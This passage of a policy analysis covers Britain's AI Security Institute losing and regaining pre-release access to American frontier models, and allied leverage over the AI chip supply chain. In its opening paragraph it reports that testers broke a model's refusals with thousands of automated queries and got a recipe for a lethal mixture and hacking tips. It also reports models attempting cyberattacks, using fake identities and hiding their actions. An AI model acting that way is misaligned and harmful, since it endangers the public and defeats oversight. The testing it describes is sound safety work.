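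Others try to defeat a model's safeguards. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report, describes one attempt. When a model refused to answer, the testers used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions until it gave them a step-by-step recipe for a lethal mixture someone could make at home. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. The institute also watches for things models do without instruction. Its recent findings include attempted cyberattacks, fake identities and concealed actions, according to Eastern Eye.

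A developer that learns before release that its safeguards fail within hours can repair them before criminals try to break them. It can also cite an outside test when someone questions its safety. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic cited the institute's work on Fable 5 in its objection to the American order, though without immediate success.

The US government has its own testing centre, CAISI, but benefits when a second skilled team looks for flaws in models that American companies and agencies use. CAISI and the British institute had worked together on Kimi K3 in July. Bloomberg calls the British institute the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models, and British taxpayers pay for it.

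The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the institute as the only body outside the US with early access to Anthropic's Mythos models that year. In April the institute showed that Mythos Preview could exploit security weaknesses. This gave British agencies early warning of what attackers might soon be able to do.

### From the request to the reversal

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute. Anthropic said in its announcement that only "a set of U.S. organizations" could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to add more partners, including foreign ones. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) counted the Opus 5.5 launch as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

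Politico reported the White House request on 24 September, two days after President Trump and Prime Minister Burnham met at the United Nations. A senior administration official told Politico that the US wanted to secure its own systems before sharing new models with partners (summarised in Stan 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The official said this was the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies".

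The security argument makes some sense, because early access gives defenders a head start. But it is a better argument for letting American agencies start first than for making British testers wait until those agencies finish, since a flaw the British found could have helped protect American systems too.

The claim about consistent policy is harder to assess. The institute had examined Mythos Preview in April and helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its June launch. The official could still be right if American agencies had received both models before the institute did, but even so, Britain had previously been able to finish its tests before release.

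British ministers made no known public threat in response. Ahmed (2026) reported on 28 September, in *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*, that Narayan wanted Britain to take a lead on the dangers of AI. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its decision after Narayan lobbied behind the scenes. The next day the British government said the institute would keep testing the most powerful models before release, according to The Next Web's *UK says it will again test OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026).

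Parts of this account rest on a single newspaper:

| Claim | Who supports it | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from the institute | The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged it | Confirmed |
| The White House asked both companies to wait | Two Politico sources, and a British official who spoke to Bloomberg | Well supported, though the White House did not comment |
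| The Office of the National Cyber Director made the request | Politico | Press report only |
| OpenAI held back a model because of the request | No named source; OpenAI declined to comment | Not established |
| The institute will keep testing before release | The British government | Confirmed by Britain |
| The White House withdrew its request | The Telegraph; Narayan said Britain had worked closely with the US to keep access | Partly confirmed |
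| Narayan's lobbying caused the reversal | The Telegraph | Press report only |

### What Britain got back

Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, gives the fullest account of the Telegraph's report and lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as the companies whose unreleased models Britain may test again. Politico's report had named only OpenAI and Anthropic, so Britain may never have lost access to Google's models.

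According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report, developers can now give Britain early access without getting into trouble with the administration. If that is accurate, Washington removed an obstacle but did not promise Britain anything, and the companies still decide whether to share their models.

No published document says how long before release the institute will receive a model, or whether American agencies still go first. The order of testing could matter a great deal. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers may give the US government up to 30 days with a model before they release it to trusted partners. Suppose that a developer hands over a model on 1 November and plans to release it to those partners on 1 December:

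| Arrangement | Time Britain has before the partners get the model |
|---|---|
| Both governments test at once | 30 days |
| Britain waits, and the US finishes in 10 days | 20 days |
| Britain waits, and the US uses all 30 days | None |

In the last case, Britain could still test the model before the public got it, and both governments could truthfully say that pre-release testing had continued. Even a few days of access would be useful, since a chatbot's safeguards have been broken in six hours, but thorough testing, like that of Fable 5, takes far longer.

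It is also unclear whether Britain received Mythos 5.1 itself. Even if it did, permission to test the model would not let British hospitals or power companies use it to repair their own systems.

Britain is not known to have given anything in return, though it may have made a private concession. It did not soften its public position. On the day of the announcement, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary", and the government was planning stricter rules on how operators of critical infrastructure report AI-related security breaches. Britain does not seem to have traded the Digital Services Tax for access either, because its dispute with the US over the tax was still unsettled in late October.

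Narayan told Bloomberg that he was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He did not mention a written guarantee, so Britain probably did not have one.

### The White House's trusted-partner list

The September request followed the same sequence as the June executive order, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* sets out how the system should work:

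- Agencies use a classified set of tests to decide how good at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
- The developer gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before any trusted partner receives it.
- The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together.

All of this is formally voluntary, and the order says that it does not authorise compulsory licences or clearance before release. In practice, the government soon had more control than the companies over who got access. Anthropic had chosen the members of Project Glasswing itself, and OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) cites two people who told CNBC that by July both companies needed government approval for their lists. The White House told CNBC that participation was voluntary, but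 CNBC's sources disagreed. After the June order, Anthropic had good reason to treat a White House request as more than a suggestion.

A company that wants to join therefore needs a developer willing to supply it and an administration willing to approve it, but it can't find out what would earn that approval. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House had finished its detailed framework by 1 August but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it. The White House later previewed the framework to selected technology companies. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (2026) reports that smaller and open-source developers were mostly left out, and that more than 25 organisations from the left and right wrote to ask for the framework's publication. It was still unpublished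 on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* called membership "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America" and reported that people outside the administration were unsure about the programme. If American companies with lobbyists in Washington could not work out the rules, a foreign ministry was unlikely to.

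Allied governments have no published route onto the list. Diplomats at the G7 in June had discussed making allies trusted partners, but there is no sign in the October reports that Britain joined the list. The institute seems to have regained its access through a separate decision, which an official could reverse without changing any rule. Secrecy also weakens an ally's bargaining position. A government that doesn't know the criteria can only ask for a favour, because it cannot show that it meets them and then complain if Washington still refuses.

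### Allies with less to lose

Other allies relied partly on what Britain learned. In April the British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said many countries were extremely interested in the institute's work after its evaluation of Mythos Preview, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). She named France, Germany and Canada as partners and planned to publish advice in July on how to evaluate models. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from Britain, those countries also lost the chance to learn about it second-hand.

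None of the October reports mentions restored or new access for another ally. The EU, which had lost its offer of Mythos access in June, can require developers to have their most capable models evaluated. But its law applies to models that companies put on the European market, so the EU has little leverage over a model that Anthropic supplies only to American organisations.

Britain's success may therefore be hard for others to copy. Canada and Japan have testing institutes, but neither had comparable access to Mythos. A government asking for access for the first time can't argue that Washington is disrupting a working arrangement. Britain could share its findings with them, as far as the developers and the US government allow. But Washington might then see a reason to give Britain less access, since any weaknesses Britain found in a model could become known to several other countries.

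### A favour or a bargain?

The October reversal is better evidence of allied influence than the end of the June controls. Fear of losing customers could explain why the controls ended, but it explains little about the reversal, because the institute is not an important customer and Anthropic could sell Opus 5.5 in Britain whether or not British testers had seen it first. A minister's lobbying is therefore a more plausible cause.

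No American official has publicly explained the change, and other explanations remain possible. The request applied until US agencies had tested the models, so it may have lapsed for some of them when testing ended. The administration was also becoming more interested in AI safety, and its new AI task force had said two days before the Telegraph's report that developers must report security incidents. Narayan also credited the recent "King Charles summit", which had brought together ministers and technology executives, so the companies may have helped to make Britain's case.

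Even if Britain did cause the reversal, Washington gave up very little. American agencies could still test every model, and the US still controlled who may use Mythos and could make the same request again. Britain's success shows that a valued partner can get a small favour. Getting access for British companies or a binding promise would be a much harder test of leverage.

The comparison with 2023 is less favourable to Britain, though not in every respect. Developers were slow to honour their early promises, so the institute probably tested more unreleased models in the first half of 2026 than in its first six months. But in 2023 Britain needed only the companies' consent, and Washington supported the arrangement. By September 2026 an informal White House request was enough to interrupt access, and Britain had to use ministerial time and goodwill to recover it. That fits two of the signs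 of a peak, since Washington withdrew existing access without compensation and the same access became harder to get.

The UK government anticipated this problem in April, when its *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI* proposed backing more British AI companies and working more closely with other middle powers. Neither measure would have produced a substitute for Mythos 5.1 by September. The institute's expertise did help, but its value to Washington depends on how well the US can test models without British help. Google, Microsoft and xAI have already agreed to American reviews before release. If CAISI grows until British testers rarely find anything it has missed, the next White House request will be harder to reverse.

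## Supply-chain inputs that allies still control, late 2026

The United States could expand its own model-testing centre within a few years. Replacing the machines, materials, memory and factories behind its AI chips would take much longer, and most of those are in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. These inputs are the allies' strongest assets, but no government is publicly known to have made supply conditional on access to a frontier model.

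### What each supplier makes

American companies such as Nvidia design AI chips, but TSMC usually makes them in Taiwan. TSMC coats silicon wafers with photoresist, a light-sensitive liquid that comes mostly from Japan, and prints the circuits with ASML's machines. The finished processor then goes into a package beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, most of it South Korean.

| Input | Share from allies and Taiwan | Main American alternative | Time and money to replace |
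|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML: 100% | Start-ups such as Substrate | Probably ten years or more. ASML spent over €6bn in 17 years |
| Photoresist, and the machines that apply it | Japanese companies: about 90% of each | Qnity (formerly part of DuPont), Lam Research | Several years, and hundreds of millions of dollars per plant |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung: about 79% | Micron | Micron plans to spend $200bn. Its first new Idaho factory is due to start production in 2027 |
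| The most advanced processors | TSMC: about 90% | Intel | TSMC's first Arizona factory took four and a half years. The whole site will cost at least $165bn |

The memory share is Counterpoint Research's estimate for the third quarter of 2025, and the other shares are common industry estimates. The replacement times for lithography and photoresist are rough judgements based on how long earlier efforts took.

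Lithography is the hardest of these inputs to replace. ASML shipped its first extreme ultraviolet prototypes in 2006, and chipmakers did not use the technology in volume until 2019. Substrate, a San Francisco company that raised $100 million in 2025, hopes to produce chips with X-rays by 2028 but has not yet shown it can do so at commercial scale. In December 2025 the US government agreed to invest up to $150 million in xLight, which is developing a more powerful light source. xLight wants to connect it to ASML's machines, so success would put more American technology into the Dutch machines without replacing them.

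Japan used its leverage over chip-making materials in July 2019, when it tightened exports of three chemicals to South Korea during a dispute over wartime forced labour. Seoul responded by spending heavily on finding other suppliers. By 2022 Japan's share of South Korean imports of hydrogen fluoride, which etches and cleans wafers, had fallen from 42 to 8 per cent. Its share for the most advanced photoresist had fallen only from 93 to 77 per cent, because that product was so hard to copy.

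Micron gives the United States a better alternative in memory, though the company makes most of its chips in Taiwan, Japan and Singapore. TSMC's Arizona factories are the most serious attempt at replacement. TSMC expects to eventually have about 30 per cent of its most advanced capacity there, which would still leave most of it in Taiwan.

Supply is already short. The International Energy Agency's November outlook lists chip packaging and memory among the shortages that limit new data centres. SK Hynix had sold its entire 2026 output by October 2025, and a month later TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the company's advanced capacity was about a third of what customers wanted. An American AI company that lost a supplier would therefore struggle to find another at any price. But chip shortages also help explain why American companies ration their models, so the access that allies want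 has become scarce along with the inputs they supply.

### How quickly a refusal would hurt

Allies could not hurt American AI companies as suddenly as the June order hurt foreign users, because data centres would keep running on the chips they already had. If American computing power would otherwise double every year, which is slower than its recent pace, a halt in new chips would leave the US with half its expected computing power after one year and a quarter after two. That would be a severe loss for companies racing one another, but they would have months to lobby, retaliate or ration.

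The delay before a cutoff takes effect also differs by input. A chipmaker refused a new lithography machine can keep using its old ones, though these need constant servicing and spare parts. Photoresist spoils, so factories can't hold years of stock. Withholding memory would have the most immediate effect, because Nvidia can't finish a processor package without it.

Most of ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines are in Taiwan and South Korea. If the Dutch government stopped ASML from supplying American factories, it would hurt Intel and TSMC's Arizona site but hardly affect the chips Nvidia buys from Taiwan. To stop those chips, it would have to cut off TSMC's factories in Taiwan, which would hurt Taiwan before any American AI company. Japan would face the same problem if it withheld photoresist. Only Taiwan and South Korea sell directly to the companies that matter most, and both rely on the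 US for protection against a hostile neighbour.

### What governments signed in San Francisco

Japan and South Korea made a broad promise about these inputs on 15 November 2026, when they signed the San Francisco Declaration, the latest product of the American-led supply-chain group Pax Silica.

Reports differ on how many governments joined the United States in signing the San Francisco Declaration. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), which relayed a Financial Times report, counted eight. The State Department's statement, as carried in Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), names nine: Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. With the United States, that makes ten signatories. Higher counts refer to other documents. *Tracking Pax Silica's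 Evolution* (Kertai, 2026) reports that by August, 25 countries had signed the group's founding declaration and 35 had signed a separate statement on AI opportunity.

The list of ten omits Taiwan and the Netherlands, two of the four main suppliers. The Netherlands had signed the founding declaration in June, as had the European Commission on behalf of the EU. Before the San Francisco meeting, EU governments complained of vague definitions, disliked the American term "superintelligence" and worried about their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). 观察者网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026) reported that the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the Commission were still expected to sign within days. But on 25 November, *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese state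 newspaper Science and Technology Daily, still counted only nine partners.

The signatories proposed five working groups:

- policies that favour innovation;
- the use of advanced AI in major industries;
- cooperation across the AI supply chain;
- "safe harbours" and supply-chain security hubs;
- the security and resilience of the technology.

They also agreed on broad definitions of the sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure that need protection. The technologies include materials, components, know-how and manufacturing capabilities whose theft or transfer could help a hostile country. The infrastructure includes ports, energy networks and communications. The declaration calls for stronger enforcement of each country's own rules on both.

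The declaration doesn't have the force of a treaty. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that the text imposes no tariffs or trade bans, and that any specific measures will depend on later decisions. The signatories have no common list of controlled technologies and have accepted no binding limits on exports to China, which the declaration doesn't name.

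Allies did not receive model access in return. The signatories stressed the importance of mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies, but no published term entitles any of them to use or test a model. American funding is also uncertain. In March the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund, less than the price of one of ASML's newest machines, which cost nearly $400 million. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) found no record showing how much Congress had provided or the department had spent.

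Allies gave up little in the declaration and got little in return, but it might still weaken their leverage slightly. Japanese photoresist and South Korean memory fit its definition of sensitive technology, and a government that has promised to keep such technology from hostile countries would find it more awkward to threaten to sell it to China. However, the working groups give allies a regular meeting at which they could ask for access.

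### Pressure on Dutch and Japanese toolmakers

The Netherlands has joined a US chip pact, but Washington wants more from it. A bipartisan bill in Congress, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, would let the US block ASML from selling some of its machines to China, according to Gore-Langton (2026), in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*. The bill aims to bring allied export controls into line with American ones. It also puts pressure on Tokyo Electron and other Japanese toolmakers, because they sell to many of the same Chinese factories.

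The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, signed the founding Pax Silica declaration in Washington on 23 June, the same week the Dutch government was lobbying there against the US bill to curb ASML's sales to China. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the government still objected in November, calling the bill's reach over those sales unacceptable between partners. On 26 November, with a vote in Congress approaching, Sjoerdsma told the Dutch parliament that the country "will not be dictated to". *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reported his warning that ASML might be unable to do any business in China. ASML had forecast in January that China would provide about a fifth of its 2026 sales.

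In 2023 the US asked the Dutch to write their own controls, and now Congress is considering a law that would make Dutch consent matter much less. This comes close to the clearest sign of falling leverage, which would be an ally negotiating the same matter twice and getting worse terms the second time. The comparison isn't perfect, because the bill goes further than the 2023 controls did and had not become law by early December. The Dutch have also resisted more openly this time.

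They object on grounds of lost sales and sovereignty. Sjoerdsma is not publicly known to have offered tighter controls in return for guaranteed access to models, although this is a rare case where Washington wants something specific that the Netherlands can refuse or at least delay. If the bill passes, the Dutch will have less to offer.

### Why allies hold back

ASML, SK Hynix and Tokyo Electron, rather than allied governments, own most of these inputs. These companies want to sell to American customers and also need American suppliers. ASML builds the light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego, and chip factories in Taiwan and South Korea use American design software and equipment from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. If the Dutch government ordered ASML to stop deliveries to the United States, the US government could stop parts from leaving California, and ASML would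 soon have trouble supplying anyone.

Washington can easily restrict South Korean chipmakers' access to American equipment for their factories in China. In August 2025 the Commerce Department revoked the standing permission under which Samsung and SK Hynix shipped that equipment, and it later gave them approval for 2026 only. Both companies make a large part of their memory in those factories, which now depend on an American decision every year.

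A threat would be more effective if the allies acted together, but each has a reason to let the others take the risk. If South Korea withheld memory, Micron would raise its prices and speed up work on its American factories. If Japan alone withheld photoresist, it would mainly damage chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea. A joint refusal would require at least three governments to accept heavy losses in support of the same demand, and they have never publicly agreed on a demand.

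American military protection matters most. Taiwan can't easily threaten the country it expects to help defend it, Japan and South Korea host tens of thousands of American troops, and European governments still want American support against Russia. Even a small chance of losing that protection could outweigh any benefit from a better AI model.

China has shown that controlling an essential input can give a country leverage over the United States when these restraints are absent. In October 2025 it announced broad controls on rare earths, which go into motors, magnets and chip-making equipment. Within weeks the two governments agreed on a truce, in which China suspended the new controls for a year and the United States suspended a rule extending its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China controls its exporters far more tightly than the Netherlands controls ASML,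 and it has no American alliance to lose. Its success is therefore good evidence that the United States will make concessions to keep an essential input, but weaker evidence that Japan or the Netherlands could obtain them the same way.

### Forethought's option of selling to China

The research group Forethought wants allies to create such leverage deliberately. It argues that the US is unsure of beating China and needs allied chips, equipment and diplomatic support to win. Allies should therefore provide them on condition that their companies get the same commercial terms as American ones and their armed forces get comparable access. If the US refuses and China would supply frontier AI instead, Forethought sees no reason for allies to keep sending chips to the US.

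That ultimately requires a believable threat to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China instead of the United States. Forethought admits this is "pretty far outside the Overton window", the range of ideas that politicians will discuss in public. It expects opinion to change as governments grasp what powerful AI means for their security.

The bargaining formula shows both the attraction and the danger. Take the later deal in which the ally has become dependent, where the total is 100, the ally's fallback is 15, the leader's is 60 and the ally gets 27.5. Suppose the threat cuts the leader's fallback to 30, since America would lose supplies and its rival would gain them:

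½ × (100 + 15 − 30) = 42.5

But suppose Washington answers that it would withdraw military protection, and this cuts the ally's fallback by the same 30 points, to minus 15:

½ × (100 − 15 − 30) = 27.5

If a threat to withhold these inputs fails, the ally is back where it started, with a much angrier US. The threat helps only if a breakdown would hurt the US more than the ally. That may be true for a united group that includes Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, but it is very doubtful for any one of them.

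China's bargaining position is also weakened because allies can already download its best open models without selling it equipment. To offer more than that, China would have to provide its restricted models too, and keep providing them after it had the equipment. Allies would be replacing one supplier that might cut them off with another.

Forethought also takes seriously the risk that the US might break a deal once superintelligence made allied chips unnecessary. It therefore suggests that allies might one day demand "kill switches" on American data centres, which would let them destroy the centres if Washington withdrew access. It expects this to become possible only very late, if at all. It also lists milder ways to secure access, such as hosting data centres, buying large stakes in AI companies once they are publicly traded, and adopting so much AI that developers would lose a great deal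 by leaving. However, widespread adoption also raises the ally's own losses if developers leave, and could make the ally more dependent than before.

### Leicht and Caffarra on trading for access

Leicht proposes that allies offer to supply more rather than threaten cuts. They would use their industrial strengths to become necessary to the American AI boom and ask for dependable access in return. For example, a German machine-builder or a Japanese robotics company could help turn AI models into factory output, which America needs to benefit from its lead.

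Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist who campaigns for a European "EuroStack" of digital infrastructure, replies that such a trade deepens dependence. Her objection has force because a European manufacturer that rebuilds its production around an American model will find it harder to leave each year, while the developer may learn a good deal about manufacturing. When the contract comes up for renewal, the European side could have a worse fallback and the American side a better one. The June order adds to the case against trading, since no contract with Anthropic would have kept its models available.

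Leicht's best answer is that Europe has nothing else to use in the meantime. European developers still trail the frontier, and hospitals and manufacturers can't wait for a complete European supply chain. Those that refuse American models may lose business to competitors that accept them, which would leave Europe with less industry to bargain with. Leicht also partly recognises Caffarra's concern and wants allies to keep several suppliers.

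They differ most on whether Europe can trade now without giving up the ability to leave later. That depends on the terms. A deal that exchanges one large investment for a general promise of access would probably prove Caffarra right. The ally would do better to supply something America will need repeatedly, such as machine servicing, new materials or yearly deliveries of memory, and to spend part of the gains on chips that can run open models. No ally has yet signed an AI deal like this, so the evidence does not settle the argument.

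### Modest pooling, and Ukraine's data

Brookings, which opposes using supply-chain positions as pressure, argues for modest pooling among middle powers, with each contributing some of what it already has and none trying to build a complete rival to the American industry. Britain could contribute testing expertise, for example, Canada electricity, and Japan materials. A small project can begin without agreement among thirty governments and gives Washington little reason to retaliate. But sharing test results or computing time would do little about the main problem, because it improves the allies' fallback only slightly and doesn't produce a substitute for Mythos 5.

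Ukraine is an example of a country trading something only it has. Its forces have collected an enormous amount of drone footage and other combat data, which developers need to train military AI. Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister who led the effort, described this data as one of Ukraine's "cards" in dealing with partners. In January 2026, after becoming defence minister, he said Ukraine would let allies train their models on the data, Reuters reported.

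The arrangement avoids several difficulties that hold back the chip suppliers. Ukraine's government controls the data, so it doesn't need to overrule a company. It can share the data with several partners without using it up. Drones and tactics change every few months, so last year's data loses value and partners have reason to return. Ukraine also benefits if better military software reaches its own troops.

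Still, Ukraine depends on foreign weapons and intelligence far more than most allies do, and no published agreement gives it a restricted frontier model in exchange for data. Ukraine has shown that a weak country can become a useful partner. Other allies may have comparable data from health care or manufacturing, but privacy law and company ownership would make that data harder to trade.

### How the answer changes with AI timelines

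Forecasts from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, give reason to doubt that allied leverage is secure until the 2030s, even if American replacements take five to ten years. The project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) reports that all its forecasters expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one leading company.

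On that schedule, the US would reach the most important period of AI development while it still needed Dutch machines, Japanese materials, Korean memory and Taiwanese factories. Each new chip, and the power to withhold it, would be worth more than ever. Allied leverage would then peak within a year or two after December 2026, and could fall quickly afterwards if AI helped American engineers copy what allies make.

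An example with invented assumptions gives a sense of the speed. Suppose that America starts replacing every input in January 2027, and that from January 2028 AI makes the remaining work go three times as fast:

| Input | Ordinary time needed | Ready at ordinary speed | Ready with AI's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, materials and chip factories | 5 years | January 2032 | Spring 2029 |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | 10 years | January 2037 | January 2031 |

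The five-year figure is for a first substantial American supply, and replacing all of TSMC would take longer. Even if AI researchers made this work three times faster, America would still depend on some suppliers for more than a year after they arrived, and on ASML for about three years. But allies would have to settle their terms in 2027 or 2028. They took most of a year to agree on tariffs, and an ally that starts by commissioning a study would probably be too late.

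Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a different view of the pace in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, and they take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they think the speed of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They also describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

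Building a lithography industry is mostly open-ended work. An AI system might design a better mirror in an afternoon, but someone still has to polish it, install it, find out why it fails and persuade a chipmaker to risk using it in production. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, the five- and ten-year estimates remain roughly correct. Allied leverage could then keep growing for several years as demand for chips rises, and would decline gradually as the factories in Arizona and Idaho expand. Allies would also gain from their hospitals, manufacturers and public services, because American companies would need partners who could put AI to use.

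The two forecasts differ less on what allies should do in 2027. For allies willing to use their position, it may be the best year to bargain if the AI Futures Project's timetable is right. If the slower forecast is right, it would still be a good year, and there would be other good years after it.
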